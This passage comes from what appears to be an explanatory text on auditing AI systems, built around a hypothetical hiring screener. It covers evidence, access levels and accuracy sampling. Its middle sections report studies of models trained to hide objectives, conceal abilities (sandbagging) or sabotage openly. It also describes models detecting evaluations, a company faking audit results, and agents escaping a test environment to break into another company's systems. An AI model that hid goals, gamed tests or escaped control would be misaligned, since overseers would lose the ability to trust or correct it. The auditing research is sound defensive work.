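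2. A control. Every rejection email contains a link for requesting a review, and the software keeps the request open until a second recruiter enters a reason. This makes it likely that a person will look at the application, but not that they will think about it. A recruiter can type "not suitable" forty times in an afternoon.
3. A measurable requirement. The supermarket must answer 95 per cent of requests within 14 days. Speed is easy to measure and the quality of a review is not, so the requirement covers only speed. If someone else starts the job on day ten, a favourable answer on day 14 is not worth much.
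4. Evidence. The auditor takes a sample of requests from the log and compares the dates. People who never noticed the link are not in the log.

Suppose the supermarket rejected 40,000 applicants last year, 400 of them asked for a review, and 392 got an answer in time. That is 98 per cent, which comfortably meets the requirement. But suppose the reviewers changed the outcome in only two cases. Nearly all the original decisions may have been right, or the reviewers may have just agreed with the score. Meeting the requirement doesn't show which. It also doesn't show why only one rejected applicant in a hundred asked for a review. The rest may have been content with the decision, or they may have missed the offer of a review because it was in small grey type at the bottom of the email.

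The auditor could run a more relevant test by giving 100 of the contested applications to experienced recruiters who see neither the score nor the first decision. If the recruiters would interview 15 of the applicants, and the supermarket's reviewers had reconsidered none of the 100, the appeals process would seem largely ineffective. But this test costs much more than comparing dates. It is also less reliable, because recruiters disagree with one another and a second auditor with a different panel might get a different number.

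Whichever test the auditor uses, they should conclude only what the evidence supports. The first test could support the conclusion "The supermarket answered 98 per cent of requests within 14 days", but not the broader claim "Applicants can contest decisions".

### Auditing a management system and auditing a product

The same narrowing occurs on a larger scale when a company gets certified under ISO/IEC 42001. The certifier's auditors check whether Pennard has an AI policy, has assigned responsibilities, and assesses risks and the effects on people. They also check whether it applies the controls it chose, audits itself and has its managers review the results. They look at records and interview staff to see whether this really happens.

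If Pennard's quarterly check found that the screener passed 50 per cent of men and 30 per cent of equally qualified women, staff would enter this in the risk register. A director might then accept the risk until the next version and have the reasons minuted. A certifier might well question that decision, particularly if it looked unlawful. But Pennard would have identified the risk, assessed it, given it an owner and set a review date, so it could quite possibly keep its certificate while selling the biased model. Quality management certification has a similar limit, since a manufacturer could in principle be certified for making a useless product consistently to specification.

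In a product audit, the auditor would run applications through a particular version of the screener and compare the results with a stated standard of accuracy or fairness. Employers and applicants would most like to have this evidence, but it goes out of date when Pennard changes the model or the prompts. A certificate for the management system gives some reason to expect that Pennard will test the next version too. Brown wants companies to have both.

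Europe's first harmonised standard has the same limitation. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything", but also explains that it covers quality management, especially the duties in Article 17 of the AI Act. A standard gives a presumption of compliance only with the requirements it covers, so Pennard could follow EN 18286 fully and still have to show by other means that its screener was accurate enough. The standards still in draft matter much more for applicants.

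Customers can easily miss the difference, particularly if Pennard puts its certificate on a web page headed "Bias-free hiring". According to the IAASB, an auditor may need to consider before accepting an engagement whether the client intends to use the auditor's name inappropriately.

### Ethics-based auditing and its critics

In ethics-based auditing, the criteria are voluntary principles that go beyond what the law requires. A company may use its own principles or adopt a published set such as the OECD's. In 2021, the drug company AstraZeneca hired an outside auditor to examine whether its use of AI in drug development matched its published ethical principles. An auditor working for Pennard might ask whether the screener treats career breaks for illness considerately, even where no law requires it.

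Critics object that a company that chooses its own criteria can choose easy ones. Pennard might promise to "apply the same model to every applicant", which would be true of a model that marked down everyone over fifty. The model would pass an honest audit, but an employer who saw only the word "ethical" on the certificate would be misled. The sociologist Mona Sloane argued in 2021 that audits could do harm by making such systems look legitimate. A company can also mislead by choosing what the auditor examines. In its guidance on sustainability reports, the IAASB suggests that an auditor consider whether the client has left out more significant programmes with worse results. Pennard could similarly submit its screener for office jobs without mentioning the one for warehouse work.

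Defenders of ethics-based auditing reply that outsiders can at least contest published criteria. If Pennard publishes the promise about using the same model, a charity for older workers can point out that it does not address age discrimination, and employers can ask Pennard why. They could not raise that objection if Pennard only called its product ethical. Outsiders can also choose the criteria themselves and audit without the company's help, as ProPublica did with COMPAS. The company that sold COMPAS disputed the findings, partly by arguing for a different measure of fairness, and researchers could then debate both measures in public.

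I find this reply only partly convincing.

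## What the auditor can see: records, logs and access to the model

An auditor needs evidence to check whether Pennard keeps its promise to "apply the same model to every applicant", and Pennard holds nearly all of that evidence. Financial auditors have always depended on the companies they examine for much of their evidence, and their profession has established rules about how far to trust it.

### How auditors rank evidence

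Auditing standards rank evidence largely by how easily the company could have shaped it. Confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider is stronger evidence than the company's own documents, and documents are stronger than what managers say. If Pennard claims to have $4 million in the bank, the finance director's word is weak evidence. A bank statement from Pennard's files is better, and a letter that the bank sends directly to the auditor is better still. Auditors also prefer originals to copies, and they trust a company's internal records more if the controls over those records work.

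The ranking holds only if the outsider's letter is genuine. Parmalat's auditors relied on a letter, supposedly from Bank of America, saying that a subsidiary of the Italian dairy company held nearly €4 billion there. Parmalat collapsed in 2003 after the bank said it had not written the letter. To guard against forgery, an auditor looks up the bank's address independently and corresponds with the bank directly rather than through the company.

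An IT auditor usually gets less evidence from outsiders than a financial auditor does, and relies more on logs, settings and repeating the controls. A log of changes to Pennard's billing program is better evidence than an engineer's memory, as long as the engineer can't edit the log. The auditor would still rather watch an administrator extract the log than accept a spreadsheet by email. They would also check that the log is complete, perhaps by comparing the number of logged changes with the number of versions on the server.

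Most of these sources have a counterpart in an AI audit:

| Source of evidence | Financial audit | IT audit | AI audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | Letters from banks and customers | Records from the firm that hosts the servers | The model supplier's usage records; complaints from applicants |
| The auditor's own work | Counting stock, recalculating figures | Performing a control again | Running test inputs through the model |
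| The company's records | Contracts, invoices, ledgers | Logs, settings, approvals | Prompts, outputs, model versions, internal test results |
| Statements | Managers' answers | Engineers' answers | Engineers' answers; the model's explanations of its outputs |

Pennard's supplier charges for each use of its language model, so the auditor can check Pennard's log against the supplier's bills. If the supplier billed for 900,000 scores and the log contains 700,000, the auditor should ask about the other 200,000. The model's explanations belong at the bottom of the table. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that the reasons language models give for their decisions tend not to match the reasoning behind those decisions. If the model marks down a nurse and gives "limited leadership experience" as the reason, that explanation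 is plausible but weak evidence of why the model gave the lower score.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) ranks the records of AI agents by who could have altered them unnoticed, as part of a wider scheme for grading auditors' independence. An agent's own account of what it did is the weakest. Logs that the agent cannot alter but its provider can are somewhat better. A provider can strengthen its logs by giving an outside witness a digital fingerprint of them, because any later edit would change the fingerprint. But the provider could have written a false entry before the fingerprint was taken, so the top grade requires secure hardware that certifies which program produced the record. Pennard's logs would probably be in the second-lowest grade, since its own engineers run the system that keeps them.

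A record that nobody could have altered may still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that took fingerprints of 3,413 public web addresses and had to exclude 82 because it might have read only part of their content. In 74 of those cases, the software had stopped reading exactly at its size limit. The fingerprints were correct, but only for the part the software had read. Similarly, Pennard could keep a perfect log of its screener for office jobs and none for warehouse jobs. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to state what it covers and what it leaves out.

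### What each grade of access can answer

Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs to the model and read its outputs. If the model scores résumés, the auditor can submit enough test résumés to find out whether men and women with the same experience get the same scores. But the auditor cannot see why the scores differ, or rule out failures on kinds of résumés that nobody tested. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it provides concrete evidence about the system and carries less risk for the company than deeper access.

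For some questions, deeper access adds little. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small models that varied in how unequally they treated two groups. They then trained a separate program to estimate the gap between each model's average predictions for the two groups, using 4 to 100 queries. Giving this program access to the models' internals reduced its average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. When the program was reasonably large, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. These models had only five inputs each and were far simpler than Pennard's, but the result probably carries over, because an auditor can measure a gap between average outputs from the outputs alone.

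Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, or some of the numbers it computes between input and output (its activations). These can help an auditor judge how much a score might change if the model ran again. Two applicants might both score 71, one because the model put almost all its probability on 71, and the other because it drew 71 from a spread of possible scores between 55 and 80. An employer with a cut-off at 70 ought to know that the second applicant could have fallen below it on another draw.

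With white-box access, the auditor can inspect all the model's weights, calculate which small changes to an input would change the output most, and train the model further to see whether suppressed abilities come back. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. If a classifier cannot predict from the chatbot's internals whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence against pandering than any number of conversations in which it doesn't pander. An auditor could run the same test on Pennard's model by removing names from résumés and trying to recover each applicant's sex from the activations. Failing to recover it would be reassuring, but recovering it would show only that the activations contained the information, and the auditor would need further tests to find out whether it affected the scores.

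The auditor needs documents and access to staff to learn what Pennard knew and how employers use the scores, because the weights don't show either. Casper and colleagues call this "outside-the-box" access. It includes training data, code, internal test results and details of how customers use the product. With these, an auditor could discover that Pennard's engineers measured a gap between men and women in March and that the company still released the model in April. Training data can also reveal where a fault came from. Researchers who examined widely used datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. But documents describe the model as it was planned or previously tested, so an auditor still has to run the current one.

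Because Pennard rents its model, it can hand over its prompts and logs and make its engineers available, but only the supplier can give access to the weights and training data. The supplier may have thousands of customers like Pennard and little reason to give each one's auditor that access.

### Audits without the company's consent

Journalists and outside researchers open test accounts, collect public web pages automatically (scraping), or ask volunteers to share copies of what a website showed them. In New York University's Ad Observatory, for example, volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the political ads Facebook showed them. Facebook shut down the researchers' accounts in August 2021, citing user privacy.

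These audits have one advantage over paid ones: the company does not choose the sample or know when the test is taking place. But their results are often hard to interpret. A researcher who sent fictitious applications to Pennard's customers would learn only who got an interview. If women got fewer interviews, the cause could be Pennard's model, the employer's cut-off or the recruiter. Donated data come from people who volunteer for research projects, and these volunteers may see different things from everyone else.

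Such researchers used to risk prosecution in the United States under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to use a computer without authorisation. It was unclear whether breaking a website's terms of service counted as unauthorised use. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, a case brought by researchers who wanted to create false profiles on hiring sites to test for discrimination, a federal judge held in 2020 that breaking the terms would not by itself violate the Act. The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in another case in 2021. Companies can still sue for breach of contract. The data company hiQ persuaded an appeals court that scraping public LinkedIn profiles probably did not violate the Act, but in 2022 it lost to LinkedIn over the terms of service.

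In Europe, data protection law covers scraped and donated data about identifiable people, including people who never agreed to take part. The Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data, but only from very large platforms and search engines, so it would not help anyone investigating Pennard. Brundage and colleagues want lawmakers and AI developers to create "safe harbours" that protect researchers who act in good faith and follow established practice.

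### The case against output-only audits

When Casper and colleagues published their paper in January 2024, outside audits of the leading models had mostly relied on black-box access. They argued that this was not enough. The results depend heavily on which inputs the auditor thinks to try. A developer that knows the tests can fix the model's behaviour on those cases without correcting the underlying fault. An auditor who finds a fault can say little about its cause, so the developer may just train the model on the failed examples.

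They also pointed out that researchers had found some of the most effective attacks on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using white-box methods to design them on open models and then transferring them. This is good evidence that white-box methods find faults that people miss. It also shows that an auditor can get some of the benefit without seeing inside the model under audit.

Most of this was an argument from the research literature, but in 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested it more directly by asking auditors to find a fault the researchers had planted. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes the design. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second program that scores its answers. Marks and colleagues invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as a preference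 for recipes that include chocolate, and taught a version of Claude about them. They trained it to pursue high scores from reward models at the expense of what users wanted, and then to conceal this objective when questioned.

Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three had its weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send it inputs and read the outputs, and failed despite extensive efforts.

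The result supports Casper and colleagues, but four teams are a small sample, and each successful team had the training data as well as the weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes their success largely to the data. If that is right, an auditor who got access to the weights from Pennard's supplier, but not to the training data, might do little better than the team that failed.

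### Later versions of the experiment

People who have played such a game once know the answer and cannot play it again. Anthropic therefore built an AI agent to take the auditors' place. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), the agent found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts. It often fixed on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many copies and pooled the copies' findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Searching the training data and examining the model's internals were both key to finding the objective. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

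In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues planted the same objective in an openly available model (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). Marks and colleagues had sometimes got their model to reveal its objective by having it write the user's next message instead of its own reply, but this method almost never worked on the new model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues also found an internal feature that was active wherever the model exploited one of the biases. No auditors took part, so nobody knows whether the feature would have led them to the objective.

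White-box methods did less well in the largest comparison, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and to avoid admitting it. An AI agent investigated each model with different sets of tools and made ten guesses about the behaviour. It succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58 per cent with its best tool, which did not look inside the model. With this tool, a helper program wrote many varied openings, and the model continued them as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. The white-box tools raised the agent's success rate on some models and lowered it on others.

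This weakens the case for white-box access but does not overturn it. In several runs, the internals contained good evidence that the agent failed to use. On one model trained to cheat on programming tests, the tool picked out features related to programming-contest formats, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and had no training data to search, so a stronger auditor might have done better. The term "black-box" also slightly understates the access used, because many commercial services do not let ordinary customers feed a model raw text in this way.

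How the researchers had trained the models affected the results at least as much as the choice of tool. On the hardest group of models, the agent averaged 22.2 per cent across all tools, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that a team of auditors with better access than the agent also could not reliably tell models that concealed their abilities from harmless ones.

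Auditors do better when the model does not hide its behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an auditor two hours to examine five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work openly. The auditor classified all five correctly. The automated agent, working alone, had flagged only one of the three saboteurs, although its roughly 2,100 transcripts contained clear examples for all three. Its summaries and average scores obscured this evidence, but the auditor found it by reading the most suspicious transcripts. An employer who accepted Pennard's average test scores without asking for the individual results could miss a serious fault in the same way.

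### Models that recognise tests

Auditors have long had to deal with people who prepare for their visits. ZZZZ Best, an American carpet-cleaning company of the 1980s, reported large profits from repairing damaged buildings but had invented most of the contracts. When its auditor asked to visit a site in Sacramento, the company's staff got weekend access to an office building and put up signs to pass it off as one of their repair jobs, which satisfied the auditor.

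Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to cheat laboratory emissions tests on diesel cars. The software used signs such as the position of the steering wheel to detect a test, then turned the emission controls fully on. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratories missed this for years, even though they measured the exhaust correctly during tests.

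Pennard could do something similar by sending résumés from the auditor's account to a fairer model. Goyal and colleagues simulated a related trick, in which a company answers a query with the model's output for a different input. With only the model's yes-or-no answers, their detection program did no better than chance, however much data it had. Access to the raw score and the internal layers together raised its accuracy by about 0.2, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A company can easily swap one answer for another, but it is harder to fake all the intermediate calculations so that they fit the input.

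A language model may behave better in an audit than in ordinary use even if nobody at the company planned any deception, because it may pick up signs that the situation is artificial, such as a made-up company or files that do not fit together. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report it published with the model in November 2026, notes increased signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated. Black-box audits of a model that can tell evaluation from ordinary use are no longer guaranteed to show how it behaves in practice, a guarantee that *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* had counted among the advantages of such audits.

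Auditors can try to make tests more realistic. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, showed a language model pairs of transcripts, one from an automated audit and one from real use, and asked it to pick the real one. If the two were indistinguishable, it would pick the audit half the time. It picked the standard audits in 4.6 per cent of pairs. When the auditing agent could use real instructions, tools and code, the figure rose to 32.8 per cent. Realistic materials helped much less when the situation was far-fetched. In a test of whether a model would resist being shut down, they had almost no effect until the researchers rewrote the scenario, and even then the judging model picked the audit only 19.3 per cent of the time.

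The more realistic coding audits did not significantly change how often the model cheated. The model may cheat equally often whether or not it suspects a test, or the audits may still not have been convincing enough to make a difference.

### Records, surprise tests and monitoring

A better approach may be to examine what the model did when nobody was testing it. If Pennard recorded every score as the model produced it, and gave digital fingerprints of the records to an outside party, an auditor could draw a sample from last year's real applications. Financial auditors sample past transactions in a similar way. The model's scores could not have been adapted to an audit that nobody had yet planned, though the sample would include only the kinds of people who applied.

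An auditor can also test without warning. With the employer's agreement, they might copy real applications, change the names, and add the copies to the ordinary queue on dates Pennard does not know. The employer would have to make sure no fictitious applicant took up an interview slot. This kind of test defeated Volkswagen's software. Researchers at West Virginia University put portable equipment in the cars and drove them on public roads, where the software did not detect a test and so did not turn the emissions controls fully on.

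Both methods cover a limited period, and Pennard may change its prompts the following week. Brundage and colleagues propose automated monitoring of the parts that change quickly, extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents, and audit findings that lapse when their assumptions no longer hold. Monitoring works best for faults that are visible in the output, such as an agent sending an email it had no permission to send. It is less effective at catching a low score given to a qualified applicant, because nobody may ever learn that she was qualified.

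### Companies' objections and the available safeguards

AI companies give three main reasons for limiting access. Auditors might leak trade secrets, such as how the company trained its model. Somebody might steal the weights and misuse them. And logs and training data contain personal information, which in Pennard's case means the work histories of people who have never heard of its auditor. These concerns have some basis, since Goyal and colleagues note that people have used even black-box access to extract training data and to copy a model's abilities into another model.

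Casper and colleagues answer that other industries manage similar risks. An auditor could run white-box tests through a special interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. This interface is hard to design because some combinations of weights and activations would let a user reconstruct the model. For fuller access, the auditor could work in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Confidentiality clauses would bind the auditor, as they do in financial audits. Casper and colleagues add that developers' employees may be a greater risk to trade secrets than auditors, since rival companies regularly try to hire them.

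Brundage and colleagues would give auditors deeper access when the audit is meant to provide more assurance. The most sensitive material might go only to a few members of the audit team, on site. The public would get a summary or a redacted report, while the board, senior executives and sometimes regulators would see the full version. Personal data are harder to protect, because removing names and other details from applications can also remove what the auditor needs to test for bias. The auditor may have to use the full records on Pennard's computers and take away only totals.

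Such safeguards can also restrict an audit so much that the auditors can answer few questions. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI allowed one outside investigation. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Using a secure room and a confidentiality agreement would not have required these limits, except perhaps some of the redactions.

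Limits like these would rule out a clean opinion in a financial audit. An AI auditor working under a private contract may have only the access they negotiated, unless a statute gives them a right of access, as the Illinois law does for audits of the largest developers. Casper and colleagues ask that auditors at least disclose what access they had and which methods they used. An employer reading the report on Pennard would want to know, for example, if the auditor had seen only the scores for 200 résumés that Pennard picked.

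## How an AI system's accuracy is tested

An auditor learns more from 200 résumés drawn at random than from 200 that Pennard picked, but most of the applications remain unchecked either way. Financial and IT auditors have the same problem whenever they test a control that people carry out by hand. They have a standard way to calculate how much they can conclude from a sample, and it works for AI systems too.

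### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose an IT auditor picks 25 of Pennard's software changes at random and finds that a second engineer approved every one. Some of the other changes may still lack that approval. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which reproduces figures from the American accountants' sampling guide, gives an upper limit of 11.3 per cent for the share of unapproved changes, at 95 per cent confidence. If the share were higher, a random sample of 25 would include at least one unapproved change more than 95 per cent of the time.

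The formula behind the table is short. If a share *p* of all the items are failures, one randomly chosen item passes with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* items all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *p* that brings this probability down to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If an auditor tests *n* items and finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate, *p*, at 95 per cent confidence is 0.113 when *n* = 25. For larger samples *p* is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if 100 items produce no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, and with 300 items it could be as high as 1 per cent. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence, an auditor needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 trials if one fails.

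IT auditors can use small samples because they tolerate fairly high failure rates. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, an auditor who relies heavily on a control might accept a failure rate of 5 per cent, which requires a sample of about 60 items with no failures. An auditor with other evidence might accept 10 per cent or more. The PCAOB reasons that a missed approval does not necessarily put an error in the accounts, since the payment may still have been proper. The acceptable failure rate may be lower for an AI system. If Pennard's agent took a million actions a year and wrongly deleted an applicant's file in one of every 10,000, it would wrongly delete 100 files a year.

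The formula also assumes that the auditor draws the trials at random and that they are independent. An auditor learns little more from thirty thousand near-copies of one résumé than from the original. A random sample without failures is also weak evidence that the system resists attacks, because an applicant who hides instructions in her résumé will look for the one wording that works.

### 900 correct out of 1,000

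Nobody expects a screening model to be perfect, so the auditor usually has to estimate how many errors it makes. Suppose Pennard claims its model is right 90 per cent of the time about whether an applicant meets a job's requirements. The auditor draws 1,000 of last year's applications at random, asks experienced recruiters to judge them, and finds that the model agreed with the recruiters on 900.

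The standard error of that result is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.0095. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 88 to 92 per cent. If the auditor repeated the test many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the model's true accuracy. Halving the width of the interval would require four times as many applications.

This interval measures only what the PCAOB calls sampling risk, the chance that a sample differs from the whole. Nonsampling risk covers everything else, such as choosing a test that does not fit the question or missing an obvious error, and it remains even if the auditor checks every application. Nonsampling risk tends to be the bigger problem in accuracy testing.

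### Two kinds of error

A single accuracy figure counts all errors equally. Suppose only 100 of the 1,000 applicants are qualified. A model that rejected everybody would be 90 per cent accurate, but an employer could not hire anyone with it. A second model that selected 120 people, 60 of them qualified, would also be 90 per cent accurate, because it would make 100 errors by rejecting 40 qualified applicants and selecting 60 unqualified ones.

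The auditor should therefore report at least two more figures. Sensitivity is the share of qualified applicants that the model finds, which is 60 per cent for the second model. Precision is the share of the people it puts forward who are qualified, which is 50 per cent. Lowering the cut-off score usually raises sensitivity and reduces precision. The employer may prefer a high cut-off because each unsuitable candidate wastes an hour of a manager's time, but a qualified applicant would much prefer a lower one, which reduces the chance of being missed.

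Researchers often use the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a measure that does not depend on the cut-off. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen qualified applicant a higher score than a randomly chosen unqualified one. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

### Workado: a test on the wrong kind of text

Workado, an Arizona company, sold software that was supposed to detect whether AI had written a text. It advertised 98.3 per cent accuracy, mainly to marketers, students and other writers. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, brought a case against the company.

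According to the FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the model in Workado's product came from an undergraduate thesis by students in Norway, who trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The 98.3 per cent figure came from tests on academic text. Workado never tested the model on the marketing copy its customers typically submitted, but the students had tested it on non-academic text and published the results. The model's best accuracy on a mixture of human and AI writing was 74.5 per cent, and it recognised only 53.2 per cent of the AI-written texts.

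The FTC called the second figure "accuracy" in its announcement, and one of its officials said the product did no better than a coin toss. That comparison slightly understates how well the students' model performed, because a coin toss would also have labelled half of the human-written texts as AI-written. If half the test texts were AI-written, and both figures came from the same test, the model must have correctly identified about 96 per cent of the human-written ones. It would then have been poor at detecting AI-written text but would seldom have mislabelled human writing, which matters a good deal to a student whose teacher uses it.

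Workado's claim was still badly wrong for the texts its customers cared about. A confidence interval would not have revealed this, because it would have applied only to academic writing. The students used large datasets, so the interval around 98.3 per cent would have been narrow. Under the FTC's final order, Workado may not advertise how well its detector works without reliable evidence. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the FTC still pursues false claims about what AI products can do, although it has cut back other AI enforcement.

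### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 in the model's documentation, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026).

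*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, with a confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.64. At the alert threshold examined, the model missed 1,709 of the patients with sepsis, or 67 per cent, and raised alerts for 6,971 patients. About one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

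Epic and the researchers had labelled sepsis cases differently, so they were measuring different things. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis but had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

Leakage may also have inflated the model's measured accuracy. It occurs when a model's inputs contain information about the answer that the model would not have in real use. Epic's model used antibiotics as an input, and doctors often order antibiotics because they suspect an infection, so a high score might just reflect the doctor's suspicion. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors* (2024) reports that when other researchers at the university used only data from before doctors had ordered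 tests or treatment, the model did no better than chance.

The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. Patel and colleagues collected figures for nine hospitals, where the model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

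Epic replied in 2021 that a higher threshold would reduce false alarms, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. That is true, but the model would then have missed even more patients, and changing the threshold does not change the AUROC.

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital could tune on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned it. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, which is consistent with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The new version performed better than the old one at every site. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one in August 2025.

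Even the better model's alerts were mostly false alarms, because sepsis is rare. When the threshold was set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of alerts were correct. At one site, about 18 in every 1,000 patients had sepsis. The model caught 11 of them but also raised false alarms for about 4 per cent of the other 982, or 39 people.

Outside studies gave mixed support to Epic's claims about its other models. Patel and colleagues pooled these studies and found an AUROC of 0.79 for a model that predicts when patients will deteriorate, where Epic had claimed 0.80. For a model that predicts deaths, they found 0.76, where Epic had claimed 0.89. Hospitals often have no outside figure to compare with the developer's. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* (2026), a review of medical AI research, found validation at outside or multiple sites in only 5.5 per cent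 of the records it analysed in detail.

### The steps of an accuracy audit

An audit of Pennard's screener would have to guard against all these problems. It might go as follows:

1. **State the claim.** "90 per cent accurate" could mean almost anything. Pennard has to specify the version of the model, the prompts, the kinds of job, the cut-off score and whose judgement counts as correct. The auditor should also settle in advance how large an error would matter.

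2. **Define the population.** If the claim covers all applicants, the auditor has to draw from all of them, including those whose files the software could not read. Exclusions can be large. Epic advises hospitals to ignore its second model's scores in the first hour if a patient has no blood count yet. Wong, Currey and colleagues therefore left out between 10 and 30 per cent of sepsis cases, depending on the site. An auditor should report such cases separately, because a hospital or an employer still has to deal with them.

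3. **Draw and label the cases.** The auditor picks applications at random, perhaps taking extra from small groups and adjusting the totals afterwards. Two recruiters then judge each application without seeing the score, and a third settles disagreements. If the first two disagree on 15 per cent of applicants, a claim of 98 per cent accuracy deserves suspicion. Using "was hired" as the label would be cheaper, but people whom the model ranked last had little chance of being hired, so the model would partly be marking its own work. The sepsis studies have a similar weakness: Wong, Currey and colleagues could count only patients whom doctors eventually tested and treated. The auditor also checks for leakage, by looking for test résumés in the training data and removing anything that employers added after their decision.

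4. **Measure error and calibration by subgroup.** A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens. Of 200 applicants to whom it gives an 80 per cent chance of being qualified, about 160 should be. A model may rank people well and still be badly calibrated. The auditor repeats the measurements for each group, such as older applicants, but smaller numbers mean wider intervals. If the sample included 100 people over 60 and the model was right about 90 of them, the interval would be about 84 to 96 per cent. (Whether each group gets through at a similar rate is a separate test, for bias.)

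5. **Stress the inputs.** The auditor changes things that should not affect the score, such as the order of the sections or the file format, and tries difficult material such as poor scans. These tests should use the whole product, including the PDF converter. That seems to be unusual. Davis and colleagues cite a count in which 57.3 per cent of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3 per cent the full system. Because the auditor picks these cases for their difficulty, the result is a list of faults, and it would be a mistake to read a failure rate from it.

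6. **Monitor after release.** Accuracy can drift as applicants, jobs or employers' habits change. Pennard can watch for unusual inputs or scores every day at little cost, but it needs freshly labelled cases to know whether accuracy has fallen. Small monthly samples are not much help. If accuracy fell from 90 to 85 per cent, a sample of 100 would usually not show it clearly, because the margin of error is about seven points either way. A sample of 1,000 would probably show it.

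Monitoring can be misleading if people change their behaviour in response to the model. Doctors who receive a sepsis alert may order more tests and antibiotics, and the definition of sepsis that Wong, Currey and colleagues used depends partly on those orders. This would make the model look more accurate than it was. They found no significant change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the new version arrived, which makes this distortion less likely at their four sites.

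### Models that write text

Suppose Pennard adds a feature that summarises each résumé in a paragraph. Many summaries could be acceptable, so the auditor can't compare the output with a single right answer. They can check whether the résumé supports each statement and whether the summary leaves out anything the employer needs. People can do this well but slowly, so developers often use a second language model instead.

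The second model, which grades the summaries, also makes mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 summaries contain an error. If the model flags 50 of those and wrongly flags 9 of the 900 good ones, it flags 59 in total. The measured error rate is then 5.9 per cent, when the true rate is 10 per cent.

To correct for this, the auditor has people check a random sample of the summaries and works out how often the grader catches real errors (here 50 per cent) and how often it fails good summaries (1 per cent). Then:

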